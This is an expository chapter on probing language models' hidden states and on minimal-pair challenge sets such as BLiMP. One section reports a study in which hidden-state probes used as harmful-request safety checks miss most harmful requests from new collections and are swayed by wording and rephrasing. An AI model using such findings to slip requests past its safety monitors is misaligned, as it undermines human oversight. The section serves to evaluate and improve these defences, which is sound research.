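Suppose a trained probe gives the squared distances in this table for "The boy with boats smiles". Each cell shows the true tree distance followed by the probe's value, which is made up for this example.

| | boy | with | boats | smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 / 0.9 | 2 / 1.8 | 3 / 3.1 | 2 / 2.2 |
| **boy** | | 1 / 1.2 | 2 / 1.7 | 1 / 1.5 |
| **with** | | | 1 / 0.8 | 2 / 2.1 |
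| **boats** | | | | 3 / 1.3 |

The ten errors add up to 3.6. The training formula counts each pair in both directions, so this sentence contributes 7.2 / 25 = 0.288 to the total. Almost half of that comes from "boats" and "smiles", which the probe places far too close together.

To turn the distances into a tree, the researcher computes the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual method, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and keeps adding the shortest link to a word that is not yet connected. From "The", the shortest link goes to "boy" (0.9). The next links go from "boy" to "with" (1.2) and from "with" to "boats" (0.8). The last word, "smiles", is closer to "boats" (1.3) than to its subject, "boy" (1.5), so the algorithm links it to "boats".

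The *undirected unlabelled attachment score*, or UUAS, is the share of true links that the resulting tree contains. Here it is three out of four, or 75 per cent, even though the tree merely links each word to the next. A program could do that without using any grammar. The one wrong link is the most important for agreement, because it ties the verb to the nearest noun.

### How much of the tree the probe recovers

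Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-made syntax trees. They tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, against several baselines. These are the main results, in per cent:

| Vectors | UUAS | Main word of the sentence found |
|---|---|---|
| Every word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
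| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Nearly half the links in these sentences join neighbouring words, so a score needs to be well above 50 to mean much. The most informative comparison is between ELMo's layer 1 and the untrained layer of the same size. Layer 1 scores 17.2 points higher, and that difference must come from training. On the untrained layer, the probe mostly linked neighbouring words in chains, with small deviations.

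The last column comes from a companion probe for depth, which trains a map $B$ so that the squared length of $Bh$ matches the number of links between a word and the top of the tree. Depth gives the direction of each link, which distances do not, because the deeper of two linked words depends on the shallower one.

The probe needs only a small part of the hidden state. Its accuracy stopped improving once $k$ reached 64 or 128, although the hidden states of ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe, but they wanted a strict test of one hypothesis, that a single linear map makes the distance between every pair of words match their distance in the parse tree.

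Hewitt returned to subject-verb agreement in a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. He applied the BERT-large probe to four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The recovered trees contained errors, such as linking "the" to a verb, but kept the subject and verb close together. This largely held even when he incorrectly made the verb plural, which suggests that the model was not just pairing words of the same number. Four sentences are only an illustration, and the verb was in BERT's input, so Hewitt does not treat this as equivalent to testing whether a model predicts the right verb form.

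Later researchers relaxed or extended the method. Li describes a 2020 study in which one linear probe recovered tree distances in many languages from a multilingual BERT, which implies that the model places syntax in a part of its hidden states shared across languages. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces the linear distance with a more flexible one. Distances alone do not distinguish a subject from an object. Diego-Simon and colleagues therefore introduced a "Polar Probe" in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). It also uses the direction from one transformed word vector to another to recover the type of each link and which word depends on which.

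### Probing current models

Researchers still use the structural probe on much larger models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it alongside the Polar Probe, and *Derivational Probing* combines it with the expected layer to track how a tree forms across layers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) keeps Hewitt and Manning's set-up, with $k = 64$, but scores each type of link separately. In the example above, this would split the overall score of 75 per cent into 0 for the subject link and 100 for the other three, making the failure easy to see. Other recent work probes for grammaticality itself.

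Researchers have also used probing to study more than grammar. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether models trained only on text represent how words sound. They trained linear probes to detect rhymes in 400 word pairs, half of which rhymed. The rhyming pairs differed in their last three letters, so the probes could not identify them by matching the spelling of their endings. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, accuracy was 79.8 per cent a fifth of the way up the network and fell to 74.9 per cent at the top. Probes trained on random vectors of the same size were about 50 per cent accurate.

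Random vectors are a weak baseline here. The probe uses the hidden state of the last token, which at the input layer contains nothing about the other word in the pair. Accuracy at that layer was still 72.5 per cent, presumably because some words or endings occurred more often in rhyming pairs than in the others. The later layers added only about seven points. A variation on the experiment gives better evidence. When Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters, so that the model processed each letter as its own token, accuracy rose from 56.3 per cent at the input layer to 85.1 in later layers. They conclude that the usual division into tokens obscures how words sound.

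Much current interest is in information that a model's answers leave out or get wrong. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) cites earlier probes that recovered world knowledge, the truth of statements and even the correct answer when a model had given a false one. In the paper's own experiments, three models that handle both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B, had to give one-word answers to questions about an image, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the best layer recovered the object's colour, size and material and the number of other objects almost perfectly, whether or not the question had mentioned them. Only the object's position was harder to recover.

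The researchers then trained probes on the model's *logits*, the scores it converts into word probabilities. Probes given the scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly recovered information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Probes given more of the highest scores also recovered an object's material and size when the question had named only its colour and shape. Some services publish such scores for the most likely words, so an outsider may be able to probe a model without access to its hidden states.

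## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

When a probe correctly identifies "boy" as singular, either the language model's hidden states were already organised by grammatical number or the probe itself learned to compute it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish these cases, and some have denied that there is any difference.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

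One approach is to run the same probe on a network that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on language modelling, translation and two other tasks with networks whose parameters they left at random values. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units then assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The simplest baseline ignored the networks and gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. These are the accuracies for the first layer, in per cent, with all of the probe's training sentences and with random samples of them:

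| | All sentences | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading in both directions | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained network (better of two) | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

Training the network added only about three points with all the sentences, but twenty with 1 per cent of them (a few hundred). With this smaller set, the untrained network fell below the simplest baseline.

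Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorised which combinations of words go with which tags. A probe can do this even with a random network, which mixes the vectors of neighbouring words into each hidden state, but it needs many examples. To test this explanation, they trained probes to name a word's neighbours from its hidden state. These probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Memorisation therefore cannot easily explain why the trained networks gave better tags, since their hidden states made the neighbouring words harder to identify.

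The untrained networks also complicate comparisons between layers. Probes tagged words more accurately from their first layer (93.8 per cent) than from their second (90.3 per cent). Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues had found the same order in translation models, and at least part of that result may come from the design of such networks rather than from what they learn.

### Control tasks and selectivity

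Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. In their control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Boy" might always count as an adverb and "boats" as a preposition. A probe can do well only by identifying the word from its hidden state and remembering the tag, and it has to guess for words that it did not meet in training. *Selectivity* is then

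$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

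The large multilayer probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than twenty on the random ones. Its score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organised its hidden states by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

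Choosing a probe is harder for syntax. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary follows one fixed rule, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was negative even though it did over three points better on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simplest probes may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a researcher may sometimes prefer the less selective probe.

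Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily at the first layer and uses their identities to guess the tags. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy might not reflect how ELMo represents parts of speech.

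This explanation is hard to reconcile with Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task. If a probe learned random tags entirely by itself, it should score equally well with any hidden states. Subtracting their selectivities from their accuracies shows that the same linear probe's scores on random tags varied: 75.7 per cent on an untrained network, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. The differences therefore came from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

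A control task also tests for only one shortcut. If the subject is the first noun in every training sentence, a probe that has learned to pick out the first noun can be highly selective without identifying subjects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

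Researchers can use a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help when the researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between states and labels. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen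 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that reads the hidden states and a probe that learns the task. They start from the assumption that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information $I(Z; h)$, the quantity in Harding's test for information. A probe's error puts a lower bound on this quantity, and the bound is loose to the extent that the probe's predictions $q$ fall short of the true probabilities $p$:

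$$H_q(Z \mid h) = H(Z \mid h) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the shortfall and is never negative. If a linear probe shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.6 bits of information about a label, and a multilayer probe shows that they carry at least 0.8, both bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the true amount. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

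The next steps are more damaging to probing. The model computes $h$ from the sentence $x$ and nothing else. Anyone who has the sentence can run the model and obtain $h$, so $h$ cannot contain more about the label than $x$ does:

$$I(Z; h) \;\leq\; I(Z; x)$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. Now suppose that the model never gives two different sentences the same hidden states. This is a mild assumption, since there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, if one ignores the limited precision of computers. One could then in principle work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two amounts are equal:

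$$I(Z; h) = I(Z; x)$$

Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different hidden states. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language, such as how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, but nothing about the hidden states.

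Their experiments used real, imperfect probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a static vector, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT's hidden states and to 0.39 bits using fastText's vectors. BERT outperformed fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on the labels of dependency links, such as "subject", but its largest advantage over fastText, in English, was about 12 per cent of the uncertainty.

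The probes estimated that BERT's hidden states held 0.06 bits less information about Basque parts of speech than fastText's vectors did. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, because its hidden states also determine which word they belong to. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to find all of the information. They acknowledge that the hidden states may matter because they make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

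Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, the multilayer probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining cues for plurals and for names in a way that did not reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler probe would mislead researchers more often. Counting mistakes shows which probe recovers the tags better, but not whether the model or the probe combined the cues.

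The proof is sound, so a critic has to reject the assumption about the purpose of probing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) does so with an extreme case. A program that assigns every sentence its own whole number preserves all the information in the sentence, just as BERT does, but nobody could easily find the sentence's subject from that number. The two representations have the same mutual information with the label because mutual information doesn't depend on how much work it takes to get the label from a representation.

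### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be predicted from hidden states. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

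In the *online code*, Bob trains the probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both of them train identical probes on that block, and she uses the result to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

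There are $K$ possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Take 80 made-up sentences with singular and plural subjects:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, trained network | Total | Bits per label, untrained network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
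| 11–20 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 41–80 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| **All** | | **23** | | **52** |

Without a probe, the message would take 80 bits. The two probes might well be equally accurate after training on all 80 sentences, but the one trained on the untrained network's hidden states needs many more examples to reach that accuracy, which makes its message longer.

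The *variational code* pays for the probe openly. Alice first sends its parameters and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over parameters that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the one that Alice fits to the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A parameter that can vary without harming the predictions needs little precision, so describing it takes few bits. In the example, the trained network might need 14 bits for the probe and 8 for the labels, or 22 in all, while the untrained one might need 42 and 9, or 51 in all.

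Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for the real tags followed by the one for the random tags, with lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (per cent) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
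| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

From the word vectors without context, the probe learned the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but describing the random tags took far more bits. The method also removed unneeded units from the probe during training. For the first layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units feeding the last two sets of weights, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the random starting values, the first layer always had a shorter code than the second, but which of the two gave higher accuracy varied.

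Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment, a probe tagged 97.8 per cent of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent from a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was about 50 per cent longer for the random version.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that a researcher who measures description length still has to choose a family of probes and, with the variational code, a way to count the bits needed to encode their parameters. Voita and Titov got consistent results across ten probe settings, but all the probes were networks with one or two hidden layers.

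### Usable information and conditional probing

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the restriction on the probe into the definition of information. The researcher first fixes a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty left by a hidden state is the lowest expected error that any member of the set can achieve:

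$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](z)\big]$$

*Usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best prediction that ignores the hidden state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' proof applies. The proof does not apply to a smaller set, because computation can then create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, deciphering an encrypted message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but makes the plans much easier for a reader to predict.

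A network layer can make information usable to a linear probe that could not use it before. Suppose a hidden state only marks the subject and object separately as singular or plural, and all four combinations are equally common. The hidden state contains one bit of mutual information about whether they match, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer computes a new value that is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can use the whole bit.

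This is a reply to the advice to use the strongest probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property, and they deliberately do not name a correct set. A linear probe tests whether the property can be recovered with a weighted sum, and a stronger probe tests a weaker claim. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but little usable information.

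Hewitt and colleagues also used the theory to improve comparisons with a baseline. Researchers usually probe the hidden states, probe static word vectors, and subtract one score from the other. Imagine hidden states that contain the part of speech only of ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Since most words are not very ambiguous, static vectors would score higher and the difference would be negative, even though the hidden states contain exactly what the static vectors lack. In *conditional probing*, both probes receive the baseline vector $B$, and only one also receives the hidden state:

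$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The second probe receives zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference in performance between the two probes measures what the hidden state adds to $B$, and it does not penalize the hidden state for omitting information that $B$ already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo's two layers, using linear probes and coarse part-of-speech tags. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Hewitt and Liang had therefore been partly right. Information about the words themselves accounted for much of the first layer's lead, but a small lead remained. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this was mainly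 information available from the word alone, and that information dependent on context lasted much longer. For named entities and sentiment, the correction did not change the pattern across layers.

### Syntax probes and nonsense words

None of these measures tests whether the labels isolate the property. In "The boy by the boats is smiling", for example, a probe for syntax trees can use meaning to link "boy" to "smiling", because boys often smile and boats do not. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues from the test sentences while keeping the syntax trees the same. They randomly replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the same grammatical type and regular English endings, so the sentence above might become "The blick by the flomps is sproving".

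They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both the ordinary and nonsense versions. One was the structural probe, and the other, which they call the perceptron probe, computes distances in the same way but is trained directly to recover the correct tree. On the nonsense sentences, the share of true links that the perceptron probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. With BERT, it still did 20.4 points better than a baseline of static word vectors and word positions.

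The structural probe was scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. A baseline that ignored the words and gave the most typical tree for each sentence length did surprisingly well. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next. Trees without labels or directions are easy to guess in part because there are few of them (only 125 for five words) and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the annotation scheme's 36 labels raises the number for five words to over one billion.

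The probes evidently relied on meaning to some extent, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. Training on ordinary sentences does not discourage a probe from using helpful clues from meaning, so the probe may miss a purely syntactic signal in the same hidden states. The researchers would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense as well, but did not have enough invented words. These words were also new to the language models, which may have computed worse hidden states for them.

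### Harmful requests and new data

Probes can fail in the same way in practical use. Several groups have proposed using them as a safety check that detects harmful requests from a model's hidden states. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the last layer's hidden state at the last token, using harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. The classifiers were over 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from the same collections.

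The probes recognised between 0 and 43.4 per cent of harmful requests from two new collections, but still classified between 79.2 and 95.2 per cent of new harmless requests correctly. So they mostly labelled unfamiliar requests as harmless rather than labelling them at random. For a safety check, missing a harmful request is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues behind the original scores. A simple classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was between 84 and 100 per cent accurate on the original collections. This shows that wording was enough to separate harmful from harmless requests, but not that the probes relied on it. To test the probes more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised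 only 8 to 37 per cent of these as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they recognised between 82.7 and 100 per cent on the two collections tested. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

The same program wrote all the paraphrases, so it probably changed more than the phrasing and may have moved them closer to the style of the harmless training examples. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that these probes relied on form and vocabulary. They are weaker evidence about whether the models' hidden states distinguish harm, because the harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections, so style and harm coincided, as the first noun and the subject do in the agreement example. A fairer test would train the probe on harmful and harmless requests in each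 style, including pairs like the bomb and the bread, and then test it on a collection it had not seen.

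## How challenge sets work and what they found

Belinkov and Glass point out that most test sets in language processing come from ordinary text, so common constructions dominate the average score and rare ones hardly count. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 newspaper sentences contain a distractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and its verb. A model that always matches the verb to the last noun fails on all 200, yet could still score 98 per cent. *Perplexity*, the usual measure of a language model's quality, is even less sensitive to such errors. It is calculated from the average log-probability of every token in a text, so the few verbs that follow a distractor barely change it. In a challenge set, the researcher decides how often each construction occurs.

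### Test suites of the 1990s

In 1996, Lehmann and colleagues described the test suites of a project called TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing). According to Belinkov and Glass, Lehmann's group thought a suite should vary constructions systematically, control the vocabulary and everything else in the sentences, cover the phenomena exhaustively, and include "negative data", meaning ungrammatical sentences that a system ought to reject. The group granted that ordinary text has the advantage of occurring naturally.

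FraCaS, a suite that Cooper and colleagues published in the same year, tests meaning instead of grammar. Its items cover phenomena such as quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, comparatives and time. In a typical problem of this kind, a system reads "Every boy is smiling" and "Tom is a boy" and must decide whether Tom is smiling.

When challenge sets returned in the 2010s, most focused on a few phenomena instead of trying to cover a whole language, and few used ungrammatical sentences. Minimal pairs are an exception, since one sentence in each pair is ungrammatical.

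### Three designs

Minimal pairs are the most tightly controlled design. The two sentences in a pair are identical except for one contrast, so a researcher can attribute a difference in score to that contrast. Belinkov and colleagues recommend the design for phenomena that are clearly marked in the grammar, such as agreement, and for gender bias, where one can swap "he" and "she". The design works less well for common sense, because changing one word rarely isolates a piece of world knowledge, and natural-sounding pairs may not exist.

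A looser design compares average scores on groups of items with and without a property, as can be done with the sections of FraCaS. The items can come from real text and are easier to collect in large numbers. But if the sentences with quantifiers are also longer, a low score on that group may be due to length rather than quantifiers.

In an adversarial design, researchers search for items that a model gets wrong. Developers learn about real failures and can add the items to the training data. Belinkov and colleagues warn that such sets become outdated quickly and lead to a "whack-a-mole" approach. Scores on these sets are also hard to interpret, since a model is bound to do badly on items selected because it failed them.

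### Ways of building the items

Templates give the researcher the most control. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used them to generate the 67,000 English pairs in *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A template fixes the order of the phrases, and a program fills it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items that the researchers annotated with grammatical and semantic features. Researchers using this method know the label in advance and can generate a thousand more pairs with almost no extra work.

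BLiMP's sentences can be odd, as in "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for implausible meanings and for sentences that differ little in structure. On the first point, Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This does not answer the second point, because a thousand sentences with nearly the same structure are a narrow test of a model.

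Editing sentences from a corpus gives more natural and varied items, but only for errors that a program can introduce reliably. An edited sentence may still be acceptable. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Turkish, where a plural subject can take a singular verb and usually does. A set built on the English pattern would wrongly penalize a model for preferring the singular verb. The original sentences may also have been in the model's training data, so *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian set, filters out such sentences.

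Hand-written sets are small but tend to cover more varied phenomena. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set with about ten hand-written pairs per construction, compares several of its predecessors. The Japanese set JBLiMP takes its pairs from the linguistics literature. Many projects mix methods. For each contrast, the Dutch set BLiMP-NL has ten hand-written pairs and 90 that ChatGPT generated and people then checked.

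Whatever the method, researchers have to check that speakers recognise the intended contrast. Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to judge five pairs from each of BLiMP's 67 groups. The majority agreed with the label for 96.4 per cent of the pairs, and individual judgements agreed with it 88.6 per cent of the time. The researchers dropped two further groups because the majority disagreed with the labels too often.

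Language models would be cheaper than human judges, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that they flagged few of the pairs that people rejected, across three sets with published human judgements. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones that other language models got wrong, so removing those pairs would raise scores and leave most of the doubtful items in place. The evidence is correlational, and people may reject a pair because of their dialect rather than because the pair is faulty.

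### Scoring a minimal pair

The usual score is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the acceptable sentence $S^{+}$ gets a higher log-probability than the unacceptable one, $S^{-}$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\log p(S_j^{+}) > \log p(S_j^{-})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Here are made-up probabilities for the pair about the boy and the boats, with natural logarithms in brackets:

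| | "... is smiling." | "... are smiling." |
|---|---|---|
| The boy by the boats | (−20.00) | (−20.00) |
| is / are | 0.10 (−2.30) | 0.08 (−2.53) |
| smiling | 0.002 (−6.21) | 0.003 (−5.81) |
| Full stop | 0.30 (−1.20) | 0.30 (−1.20) |
| **Total** | **−29.71** | **−29.54** |

The model gives "is" a higher probability than "are", but it fails the item because "smiling" is more probable after "are". It would pass the same item under what Warstadt and colleagues call the *one-prefix* method, which compares only the probabilities of the two verbs after the shared beginning. They compared this method with whole-sentence scoring on the parts of BLiMP that allow both, and the averages were broadly similar. For one model, Transformer-XL, whole-sentence scores were much lower on subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the words after the verb often reversed a correct ranking of the two verbs.

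Scoring whole sentences also requires deciding how to account for length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large collection of language-model tests, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. This can reverse a result. If the acceptable sentence scores −12 over six tokens and the unacceptable one −13 over seven, the acceptable sentence has the higher total but the lower average (−2.00 against −1.86). Another measure, SLOR, also subtracts the log-probability the words would have based on their frequency alone, so that rare words do not lower the score.

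For a masked model such as BERT, the substitute for a sentence's log-probability is the total that one gets by hiding each token in turn:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid S \text{ without } w_i)$$

A wrong verb can lower several terms of this sum. In "The boy by the boats are smiling", the model may assign a low probability to "are" because the subject is singular, and also to "boy" when it guesses that word with "are" visible. But if the model splits a rare word into two tokens, it can use the visible token to guess the hidden one, so the sum can overstate the word's probability.

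### Agreement in real and nonsense sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg introduced this kind of test for neural language models in 2016. They extracted English sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. They used more than a million examples to get enough of the rare sentences with distractors, which are nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A recurrent network trained specifically to predict the verb's number made errors in fewer than 1 per cent of cases overall, but did worse on sentences with distractors. Networks trained only as language models made many more errors on those sentences.

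In ordinary sentences, meaning can help a model choose the right verb form. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) removed this cue by replacing the content words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, which made the sentences nonsensical but kept their structure. Recurrent language models in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian still predicted agreement well above chance, and in Italian they were not far behind people.

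Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates to test agreement, reflexive pronouns ("himself") and *negative polarity items*, words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or a similar context. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences, a method that later became standard. A recurrent language model did poorly on many of the constructions. It improved when the researchers also trained it on a syntactic task, but remained well behind people. The templates used fewer than 200 different words, so the test could show little about how models handle new words.

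### BLiMP

BLiMP made the approach much broader. Its 67 groups of 1,000 pairs cover 12 phenomena, most of which Warstadt and colleagues found in syntax textbooks. They tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, as well as neural models. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Phenomenon | Example | 5-gram | Recurrent network | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
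| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / \*herself. | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / \*disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / \*boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly / \*ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
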